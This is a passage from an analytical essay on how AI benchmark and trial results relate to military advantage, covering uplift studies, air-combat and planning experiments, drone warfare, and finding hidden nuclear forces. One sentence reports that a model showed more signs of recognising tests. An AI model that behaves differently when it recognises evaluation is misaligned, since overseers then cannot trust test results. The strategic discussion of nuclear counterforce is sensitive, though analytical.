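OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent after the company changed two settings. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. On ARC Prize's non-public games, Sol had scored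 7.8 per cent with the official harness. Many news reports, including TNW's, then compared that figure with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which greatly exaggerated the progress between the two models.

Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the setup with OpenAI's features is closer to what a customer would use. An intelligence agency that tested a rival's model with basic software could badly underestimate what the rival can do with it. Better software can also make an existing model more capable without new training, and outsiders may have little warning.

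ARC Prize set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In OpenAI's preferred set-up, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It therefore outperformed typical first-time players who finished those levels, but the result doesn't show how it compares with experienced puzzle solvers.

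"Human level" has two meanings here. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the public games, because the scoring system penalises unnecessary actions and unfinished levels. Astra's 62.7 per cent is well below the first standard and above the second, although Astra's score and the human average come from different sets of games.

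### Randomized trials

The comparisons so far are between a model and a person. Armed forces will often have people use the model, and then the more important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The most reliable way to measure uplift is to assign people at random to work with or without the model. Talent and motivation then differ between the groups only by chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the model.

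Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial on the kind of laboratory work that the virology exam covers. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only ordinary internet sources. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

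Too few novices finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect. AI might have made no difference, or it might have doubled their chance of finishing. The Wilson intervals for the success rate are roughly 2 to 13 per cent with AI and 3 to 14 per cent without. A related calculation gives a range for the difference between the groups, from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group.

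The AI group did slightly better on single tasks, with a higher success rate on four of the five. In growing cells, its success rate was 69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the other group. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with AI reducing success.

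Small gains of this sort could still matter over a long procedure. If novices have a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at each of five independent steps, about 5 per cent of them will finish the procedure. If AI raises the chance at each step to 65 per cent, about 12 per cent will finish. A trial with 77 people in each group would probably fail to detect that difference.

The exam and trial results are consistent because they measured different things. A model can know more than an expert and still be unable to turn a novice into one within a few weeks. The exam compared models with experts at answering well-posed questions. In the trial, a novice had to notice that something was wrong, describe it properly, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand.

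The trial does not show that current models are equally unhelpful. Developers have released several generations since mid-2025, and newer models may be better at guiding a confused user as well as at answering questions. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. But that is the company's own classification, and measuring what people achieve in a laboratory would provide much stronger evidence. Even for newer models, a high exam score is not enough to establish uplift.

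The trial also does not apply directly to states. A government weapons programme would employ trained scientists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack. A trial with novices cannot show whether this expertise would reduce the benefit of AI, because the scientists already know more, or increase it, because they can use the advice.

Randomized trials are becoming harder to run even in software, which requires no laboratory. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now use AI agents to work on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure. One alternative is to give everyone AI and vary the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for further training an AI model. Those with Fable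 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it did not compare either model with working without AI.

### Real work

Records of AI in everyday use avoid the artificial conditions of a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the tasks of the company's researchers on their own. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

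These success rates are much lower than the time horizons would suggest. METR's lowest estimate in June was that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks of about 11 hours. Four months later, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to score them.

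However, the figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's success rates are its own estimates, and its researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Some failures may also occur because the agent lacks information about a project that an employee would have but a new contractor would not.

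An outside test had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on the institute's own work tasks. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a model can lead the benchmarks and still not be good enough to replace the staff of a small research organisation.

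The public evidence therefore supports the first premise best for tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers, such as finding a flaw in a program. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended work that depends on judgement or on knowing an organisation well. Yet OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and an agent that fails half the time is still useful when its failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

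### What changes in war

Most of these tests have no opponent. Witkin quotes METR's statement that none of the tasks in its original study involved other autonomous agents, and that competing with such agents would probably make the tasks harder. METR also acknowledged that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. The games in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules and do not adapt to beat the player. In war, an enemy would study an AI system to find situations in which it fails.

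An air defence system's success rate can depend heavily on how many missiles arrive at once. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, cites reports that Israel's Iron Dome stops 90 per cent of missiles launched against the areas it covers, but warns that enough missiles arriving quickly would overwhelm any such system. For example, a defence that could engage 50 missiles at once and hit 90 per cent of them would stop 45 missiles whether 50 or 200 arrived together, so its success rate would fall from 90 per cent to 22.5 per cent.

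An image classifier might find 90 per cent of launchers in the open and 40 per cent of those under nets. If a tenth of the launchers in the test are under nets, it will find 85 per cent overall. If the enemy covers four-fifths of its launchers, it will find only 50 per cent. An analyst who knew both rates could have predicted this drop, but not the effect of a decoy that the enemy has not yet used, because nobody has measured the classifier's performance against it.

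Kuntz argued in June 2025 that the US Department of Defense lacked the tools to predict the effects of AI. Some individual programmes had excellent measures, but she saw no sign of department-wide measures that could inform decisions in the field, in a command centre or in a wargame. The department's guidance called for AI that was responsible and reliable, among other qualities, but these terms are too general for a commander to estimate how often a system will be wrong. She thinks AI could repair many weaknesses in American military power, but only if commanders can predict its effects with confidence.

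A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. According to passages of OpenAI's safety documentation quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders often cannot see the best evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying they could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy, since a published failure rate would help an enemy decide how to attack. A classified system could be better than any public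 model because it has secret data and purpose-built software, or worse because the military took years to buy it. Public scores cannot show which is true, but a rival government may have little other evidence.

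## When better performance becomes military advantage

Two premises in the argument for instability connect a test score to military power. Premise 2 is that performance at a task limits what a military can do, and premise 3 is that the leading state deploys the improvement before its rival adapts. Conventional war is a good test of both premises, because armed forces have already used AI in combat and historians know how earlier technological leads turned out.

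### From a task to the military balance

Suppose a company writes software that beats human pilots in simulated dogfights, the close-range duels between fighter aircraft. The route from there to the military balance runs through task performance, a working system, a trained unit, a campaign result and the enemy's response:

1. The software has to beat good pilots consistently in the simulator.
2. It has to work in a real aircraft, with sensors that make mistakes and a radio link that an enemy may jam.
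3. A squadron has to train with the aircraft until pilots know what to leave to it and mechanics can keep it flying.
4. The squadron has to change the result of a campaign. It will not do so if the enemy is winning by hitting airfields with missiles.
5. The gain has to outlast the enemy's response, which might be to copy the software, jam it or stay out of close fights.

A gain in one task usually produces a smaller gain in overall military performance. If AI software doubles the number of enemy aircraft an air force shoots down in dogfights, but dogfights account for only a tenth of the aircraft it shoots down, its total rises by a tenth. The overall gain is larger when the task was what limited performance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer 2026) argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations can achieve, and that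 AI will relieve it.

Analysts use net assessment to study whether and how better performance becomes military advantage. They ask how two particular forces would fight each other, given their training, supplies, habits and likely reactions, and how the comparison will change over the years. The US Department of Defense set up an office for this work in 1973. At its director's request, RAND held a workshop in May 1976 on differences in how the United States and the Soviet Union exploited technology. One paper compared how three naval powers brought aircraft into their fleets in the 1920s and 1930s. That history shows the risk of judging by technology alone. Britain had the first true aircraft carrier, but its air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of those two decades, and the American and Japanese navies overtook Britain's.

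In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) applies similar thinking to AI. He proposes judging a system by how well its people, data, models and institutions together suit the conditions of the operation, which is a much harder test than whether the model gives good answers.

### RAND's four competitions

In January 2026, Burdette and six colleagues at RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which divides war into four contests that recur in almost every campaign: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They considered how each would change if AI removed the limits of human brainpower.

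They expect quantity to gain most. Their reasoning draws on the square law, a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed around the start of the First World War. Suppose side A has *A* aircraft, each of which destroys *a* enemy aircraft per minute, and side B has *B* aircraft that each destroy *b*. Side B then loses *aA* aircraft a minute and side A loses *bB*. It follows that

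*aA*² − *bB*²

stays constant throughout the fight. Side A wins if this quantity is positive and side B wins if it is negative. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

For example, 100 aircraft that are each four times as effective as an ordinary one are an even match for 200 ordinary aircraft, because 4 × 100² = 200². Suppose an ordinary aircraft shoots down one enemy every 100 minutes. In the first minute, the 200 ordinary aircraft destroy two of the better ones, and the 100 better ones destroy four. Each side has lost 2 per cent, so the ratio stays at two to one until both are gone. The number of aircraft is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

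Under the law, a side outnumbered two to one must be four times as effective to fight evenly. Once the sides are evenly matched, a further improvement can have a large effect. If AI raised the 100 aircraft from four times as effective to eight times, they would destroy all 200 opponents and have about 71 aircraft left.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the RAND study's historical benchmark, which is Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. It was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, but under the square law the Mustangs needed only a threefold advantage in numbers to match it. The RAND analysts treat nine to one as roughly the best any side can hope for against a capable opponent. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter similar to the experimental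 XQ-58 Valkyrie would. An uncrewed force three times as large as a J-20 force would therefore cost about two-thirds as much. With equal budgets, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as the uncrewed fighter to keep up.

ScienceBlog opens with a battle between 300 superb aircraft and 950 cheap ones, and claims that the cheap force wins "every time" even though each superb aircraft is nine times as effective. The cheap force wins by 902,500 to 810,000 under Lanchester's square law, which multiplies effectiveness by the square of numbers. But that law assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at an enemy throughout the battle. When neither side can aim at particular targets and both fire into an area, Lanchester's linear law applies, and strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. The 300 aircraft then win easily, by 2,700 to 950.

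Real battles depart from the square law in other ways too. Terrain may prevent most of a force from fighting. At Ein a-Tinna in Lebanon in 1982, 6 Syrian tanks held off 30 Israeli ones because the ground forced the Israelis into a single column, where only the lead tank could fight. Commanders also usually withdraw long before they have lost everything. In the Pacific, a cheap aircraft might lack the range to reach the battle. The Mitchell Institute's *The Need For CCAs for Disruptive Air Warfare* (2024), which favours uncrewed combat aircraft, says they will need investment in supplies and bases across the region.

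Adding up such duels is also unlikely to predict a war. According to the Dupuy Institute, the military historian Trevor Dupuy thought that models built up from fights between single weapons would miss the effects of friction, the accumulated delays and accidents of war. The institute reviewed efforts to check combat models against real battles and found almost no new work between 1997 and 2005. The law is best used to show the direction of a change's effect.

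On hiding and finding, the RAND study expects AI to combine data from many sensors quickly, but also to help the hider. ScienceBlog describes "fog of war machines", programs that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. It adds that combining sensor data is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. That proves less than it seems to, because a finder rarely needs a perfect solution and approximate methods are often good enough. The stronger point is that no program can analyse information that its sensors did not collect. (Hidden nuclear forces raise this problem in its most serious form.)

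The study predicts that AI will do little to change which form of command works best. Most Western armies aim for mission command, in which senior officers set the objective and local units decide how to reach it. AI could make headquarters much better at planning, but units at the front would still know things that headquarters does not. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to presume that most future operations will have poor connections or none, which makes it risky to rely on a distant AI planner. In cyber operations, the study predicts that AI will help defenders in the long run, mainly by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it.

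The study offers a framework and a preliminary assessment, so it can suggest the direction of change but not its size or speed. It also leaves open who would gain. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power that has larger forces. But such a power could build cheap drones too, and China has far more factories to make them. The four-competition study's recommendations, as reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, include a warning against planning on an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage", which is in effect advice not to rely on premise 3.

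### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The conditions favoured the program. It had its opponent's exact position at all times, the aircraft had only guns, and the pilot had to fly in a virtual reality headset. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which American pilots are not allowed to use in training because of the risk of collision.

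Moving such programs into a real aircraft took more than two years. In December 2022, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, and safety pilots sat in the cockpit throughout. DARPA did not reveal who won. In 2025, Saab and Helsing had an AI program fly a Gripen E fighter in mock combat beyond visual range. This was a more useful test because most air-to-air victories in recent decades have come from missiles, often fired at aircraft the pilot could not see.

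CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes a US Air Force plan to field thousands of cheaper uncrewed aircraft that fly under the command of pilots in crewed fighters and need no step-by-step instructions. Their main attraction is that commanders can risk losing them. The plan does not depend on beating human pilots in dogfights. Software that flies somewhat worse than a good pilot could still shift the balance if it let an air force put three times as many aircraft into a battle. Two prototypes of these aircraft first flew in 2025, five years after Heron's victory.

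### Machine and human planners

The US Air Force has also tested AI on planning, in experiments called DASH. The task is to produce courses of action, which are outline plans specifying, for example, which aircraft should strike which targets with which weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked.

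The third experiment, in September 2025, examined quality as well as speed. Henley gives the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

That is a large difference, but it is between the best tool and people in general. Comparing the best tool with the best human team would have been fairer. The conditions were also difficult for the people. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), most participants knew Air Force air operations, but some of the problems involved other services, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant had only two years' training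 and no experience of electronic warfare. All of them had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure.

The most successful tool needed considerable human help. Its developers had reorganised all the data and spreadsheets and rewritten the background material so that the software could use them. The experiment used unclassified stand-ins for the real networks and data, and organisers had to add events such as airfield closures due to weather by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

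He also said that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in developing a plan that a force can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save only about 7 per cent of that time. The Air Force could automate other steps too, but some of the delay comes from rules about who may decide. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that air battle managers have no authority to order space or cyber operations, so they have to prepare the information and pass it to someone who does.

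Faster planning can also create a backlog of solutions for officers to review. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes for each problem, which has about 300 solutions on average. The systems rank their own solutions, so the officer could review only the top few, but would then rely heavily on the ranking being good.

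Later trials appear to support the finding on speed. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund saying that early data from a larger experiment in May showed a significant increase in speed, although the analysis was still under way. The experiments are good evidence that AI can draft plans faster than people, and sometimes better, but they have not yet shown that a force with such tools wins more often.

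### Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, the clearest measured effect of AI is on small attack drones. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator during the final approach. With AI guidance, the operator marks the target and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar (2025) reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs nearly seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and between one and two with it.

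Loss of the radio link was therefore a real limit, as premise 2 requires, but it had more than one solution. In 2024 Russia began steering drones through long fibre-optic cables, which no radio jammer can block, and Ukraine soon did the same. Neither side's drones produced a breakthrough in the following year, although they made it very dangerous to move near the front. An AI guidance system that multiplies hits per drone by five greatly helps the unit that has it, but it matters much less in a war where both sides adapt every few months.

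In 2026 the United States used AI much more widely against Iran. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages (the groups of aircraft and weapons for each raid), and that they struck more than 13,000 targets. Over 39 days, that is more than 330 targets a day. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury, AFSOC chief says*, Seck (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credited a machine learning tool with saving aircraft.

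It is hard to know how much of this to attribute to AI, because the United States already had overwhelming air power and nobody can rerun the campaign without the software. Conley is well placed to judge his tool, but measuring its effect would require comparing similar flights with and without it.

Scharre (2026), in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future"), writes that the United States did not achieve its aims despite the number of strikes in the campaign, and that Iran still controlled the Strait of Hormuz at the time of writing. Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including an E-3 radar plane worth about 300 million dollars, and seven American service members died. More and faster strikes did not remove Iran's ability to hit back, so the speed of targeting was probably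 not the main limit on what the United States could achieve.

Iran may have used AI too. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* cites reports that Iran used commercial models to find and target American bases. If the reports are correct, a much weaker state had some of the same help in the same war.

### How quickly armed forces change

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) explain why good AI might change war slowly. They treat AI as a way to make predictions easily, such as whether an object in a photograph is a tank. Those predictions require data, and decisions also require judgement about what is worth doing. As predictions become easier to make, good data and judgement become more valuable, and both are scarce in war. They therefore expect AI to work best in routine tasks such as supply, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and worst in command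 and strategy.

The most successful tool in the third DASH experiment fits this account, since it depended on people who had prepared the data. *The Data Is the Target* describes a near miss that also fits, in which the US military almost boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. An enemy can also attack the data. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* examines attacks on data, algorithms and computers, and finds that military AI does not produce "shock and awe" by itself.

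In his earlier book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues instead that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise, so few states have mastered them. Cheap weapons that fit existing habits spread widely. By this reasoning, an AI tool that helps an analyst search photographs should spread quickly, while a force of thousands of uncrewed aircraft should spread slowly and give an advantage to whichever state reorganises first.

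RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) illustrates what such reorganisation involves. The best military staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time, and soldiers in the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by their walk. New software has to fit into teams like these. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) likewise highlights integration as the key to China's goals for military AI.

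Biddle (2004) argues in *Military Power* that success in battle depends mostly on force employment, which is how an army uses what it has. Since 1918, armies that disperse, take cover and combine different weapons well have survived much greater firepower than armies that do not. He tested this by simulating a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in which American forces destroyed an Iraqi brigade with few losses. When he corrected the Iraqis' mistakes in the simulation, such as badly prepared positions, American losses rose sharply even though the technology was unchanged. A system that finds vehicles easily in a test may therefore do badly against a skilled enemy, even if it does well against a careless one.

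AI is software, which spreads faster than ships or tanks, and this is a fair objection to using aircraft carriers as a model. A developer can send an improved guidance program to thousands of drones overnight. But rivals can also copy software quickly. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that most AI discoveries will come from companies and universities and will reach America's rivals rapidly. It urges the US government to use the short period before that happens.

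Premise 3 depends on the gap between the dates on which the two sides field a capability. Suppose the leader needs two years to field a breakthrough, while the rival discovers it a year later and needs three years to field it. The leader has an advantage for two years. If software cuts the fielding time to three months for both, and the rival can copy the breakthrough after six months, the advantage lasts only six months. But if the rival's armed forces still need three years to retrain and reorganise, it lasts more than three years. Easy copying therefore shortens the lead when both militaries adapt equally fast, but a leader that adapts faster can keep its lead even after the rival has the code.

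### Two earlier leads

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. It was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten heavy guns, where they usually had four. It made every older battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own fleet, which was the largest in the world. Heavy guns and speed limited what a battle fleet could do, so the advantage was real. But the idea was not a secret, and the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships. Germany's first such ship entered service in October 1909, less than three years after Britain's.

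Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that the new ships could move between the Baltic and the North Sea, and it did not finish until June 1914. Britain's lead in design had lasted three years, but it still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war broke out that summer, mainly because it had stayed ahead in shipbuilding.

The American nuclear monopoly is a harder test for the view that change is slow, because no one doubted that the weapon was revolutionary. The monopoly lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Just before that test, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up sooner, and a state stealing an AI model would need to take even less.

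During its four-year monopoly on atomic weapons, the United States had trouble turning them into usable military power. It had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. In January 1949, General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered his crews to fly a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

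Neither lead gave its owner lasting dominance, which counts against the strong form of premise 3. But both depended on scarce hardware, and an AI system that runs on existing computers could spread through a whole force much faster than battleships or bombs did. The Dayton exercise is the better guide to what would still take time, because LeMay's crews already had the bombers but needed years of practice to use them well.

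## Finding and destroying hidden nuclear forces

A state that tries to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal has one attempt, cannot rehearse it against the real targets, and may lose many cities if it misses a single submarine. In a conventional war, a commander who misjudges a new system can often correct the mistake before the next battle. AI that reads sensor data better than people is only one part of an attack on a nuclear arsenal.

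*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that deterrence will probably survive. They agree with Pimpale on many of the technical facts and disagree mainly about whether an attacker could build everything it needs before the defender adapts.

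### How the weapons hide

Missiles in silos sit in known places and depend on thick concrete and a quick launch to avoid being destroyed. Submarines and mobile launchers depend on staying hidden.

Seawater hides submarines from most sensors. Radar barely penetrates it. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Engineers design the propellers, hull coatings and machinery to be as quiet as possible. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide. American missile submarines disperse across the open ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", waters close to home that their navies can defend.

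The ocean is also too large to attack at random. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles. Each charge therefore covers about 16 square miles, so covering ten million square miles would take more than 600,000 charges.

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile. Russia, China and North Korea use them for long-range missiles, but the United States does not. Crews hide the launchers under nets and bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, at night or under cloud. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their launchers in known garrisons during peacetime and disperse them only in a crisis.

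An attack without warning would therefore have to find only the few submarines at sea, and Pimpale considers this the most feasible kind of attack. But it would require months of preparation across several military services, and if the plan leaked, the target country could move its launchers onto the roads and send more submarines to sea. A leader is also much more likely to consider a first strike during a crisis, when the weapons are hardest to find.

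### Searching the ocean

The United States was once good at tracking Soviet submarines. It laid microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where submarines had to pass to reach the Atlantic. The microphones gave a rough position, which aircraft and other submarines then narrowed down. When longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay near home, the US Navy towed microphones behind ships and tapped undersea cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s claimed to know exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

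That success depended on geography and on noisy submarines, and Winter-Levy doubts that it was ever enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost the ability since. He lists several ways to recover it, each with its own limit:

| Sensor | What it picks up | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Noise from the submarine | Background noise of the ocean |
| Active sonar | Echo of a sound pulse | Range of 50–100 km, and the pulse reveals the searcher |
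| Magnetometer | Magnetic disturbance from the hull | A few hundred metres, or perhaps 6 km with superconducting sensors |
| Satellite radar | Wake on the surface | Works best on shallow or fast submarines, and not under ice |
| Satellite laser | Reflection from the hull | Depth of about 200 metres, and no cloud or ice |

AI can help pick a faint signal out of noise, combine readings from different sensors and steer underwater drones, but it can't change how quickly a signal fades. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so doubling a detector's range requires eight times the sensitivity. Covering ten million square miles of ocean would take roughly 230,000 detectors, even if each had a range of 6 km.

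Lasers have a similar problem. Pimpale reports that China is developing a laser that could reach a depth of 500 metres. But even in the clearest ocean water, blue light loses about 2 per cent of its strength with each metre. Going from 200 to 500 metres adds 600 metres to the round trip, which would make the reflection about 180,000 times weaker.

Pimpale's most speculative candidate for detection is the neutrino, a particle that nuclear reactors emit in huge numbers and that no shield can stop. One established detector contains 50,000 tons of water, but researchers have recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only three kilograms, which makes Pimpale more hopeful. However, the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of its distance from the reactor, so a detector 20 km away would receive a millionth as many as one 20 metres away.

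Most specialists doubt that the oceans will become transparent. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez) examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI-enhanced passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that navies can use the same new technologies to protect their submarines. The Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad* is more pessimistic, but also predicts that drones will make American submarines only "incrementally easier to find, fix, and track".

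Pimpale accepts that no single sensor would be decisive, but he expects an attacker to combine them, for example with satellites to find a submarine and drones to follow it. He thinks a state with a large enough AI lead could have a useful system within two to four years. But the drones would need a quiet source of power for long pursuits, and small drones have less sensitive sensors. A submarine could also lead its pursuer past friendly warships or microphones, a practice the Soviet navy called "delousing".

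### Telling a launcher from a truck

Mobile launchers are much easier to detect than submarines. Commercial radar satellites can already image moving trucks through cloud, though mountains block their view of some areas. Pimpale writes that these satellites currently pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, so a crew can stay under cover during each pass and drive between passes. Enough satellites would close these gaps. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new tracking network in 2028.

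The attacker would then have to tell launchers from ordinary trucks. Suppose a country has 100,000 trucks on its roads, 100 of which are launchers. A classifier recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other trucks. It finds 99 launchers but also flags 999 ordinary trucks, so only about one in eleven flagged trucks is a launcher.

Analysts can work through a list of 1,098 flagged vehicles in peacetime, but during an attack they would have only minutes. The alternative is to strike every vehicle on the list. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, too few to hit each vehicle once.

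A second sensor with the same error rates would reduce the list to 98 launchers and 10 trucks if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. But the two sensors would share some errors. A truck carrying a long cylindrical tank might look like a launcher to both, and a good decoy would. Continuous tracking could help more, because nobody would have to pick a launcher out of the traffic if satellites had followed it from the moment it left its garrison.

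The missile then has to arrive while the position is still accurate, and better image analysis does not shorten its flight. During a 30-minute flight, a launcher driving at 60 km an hour can move up to 30 km in any direction. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km, the area where the launcher could be is 36 times the area the warhead covers. With a 10-minute flight, it is only four times as large. The launcher may have few roads to choose from, which helps the attacker, and updating the missile's target in flight would help even more.

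Defenders can respond cheaply at first. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and adding cloth blocks cameras. Pimpale estimates that building these covered tunnels on remote government roads would take weeks or months. If the attacker then used satellite lasers to detect exhaust leaking through the mesh, the defender could seal and ventilate the tunnels or switch to electric launchers. These defenses would then resemble the fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. The launchers might survive, but the force would no longer be cheap or free to use any road.

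Lalwani emphasises the first stage of this contest, in which netting and decoys require no advanced AI, while Pimpale emphasises the later stages, in which the defender's costs rise. Both are right about the stages they emphasise, so the outcome depends on whether the attacker can strike before the defender puts up netting.

### Destroying everything at once

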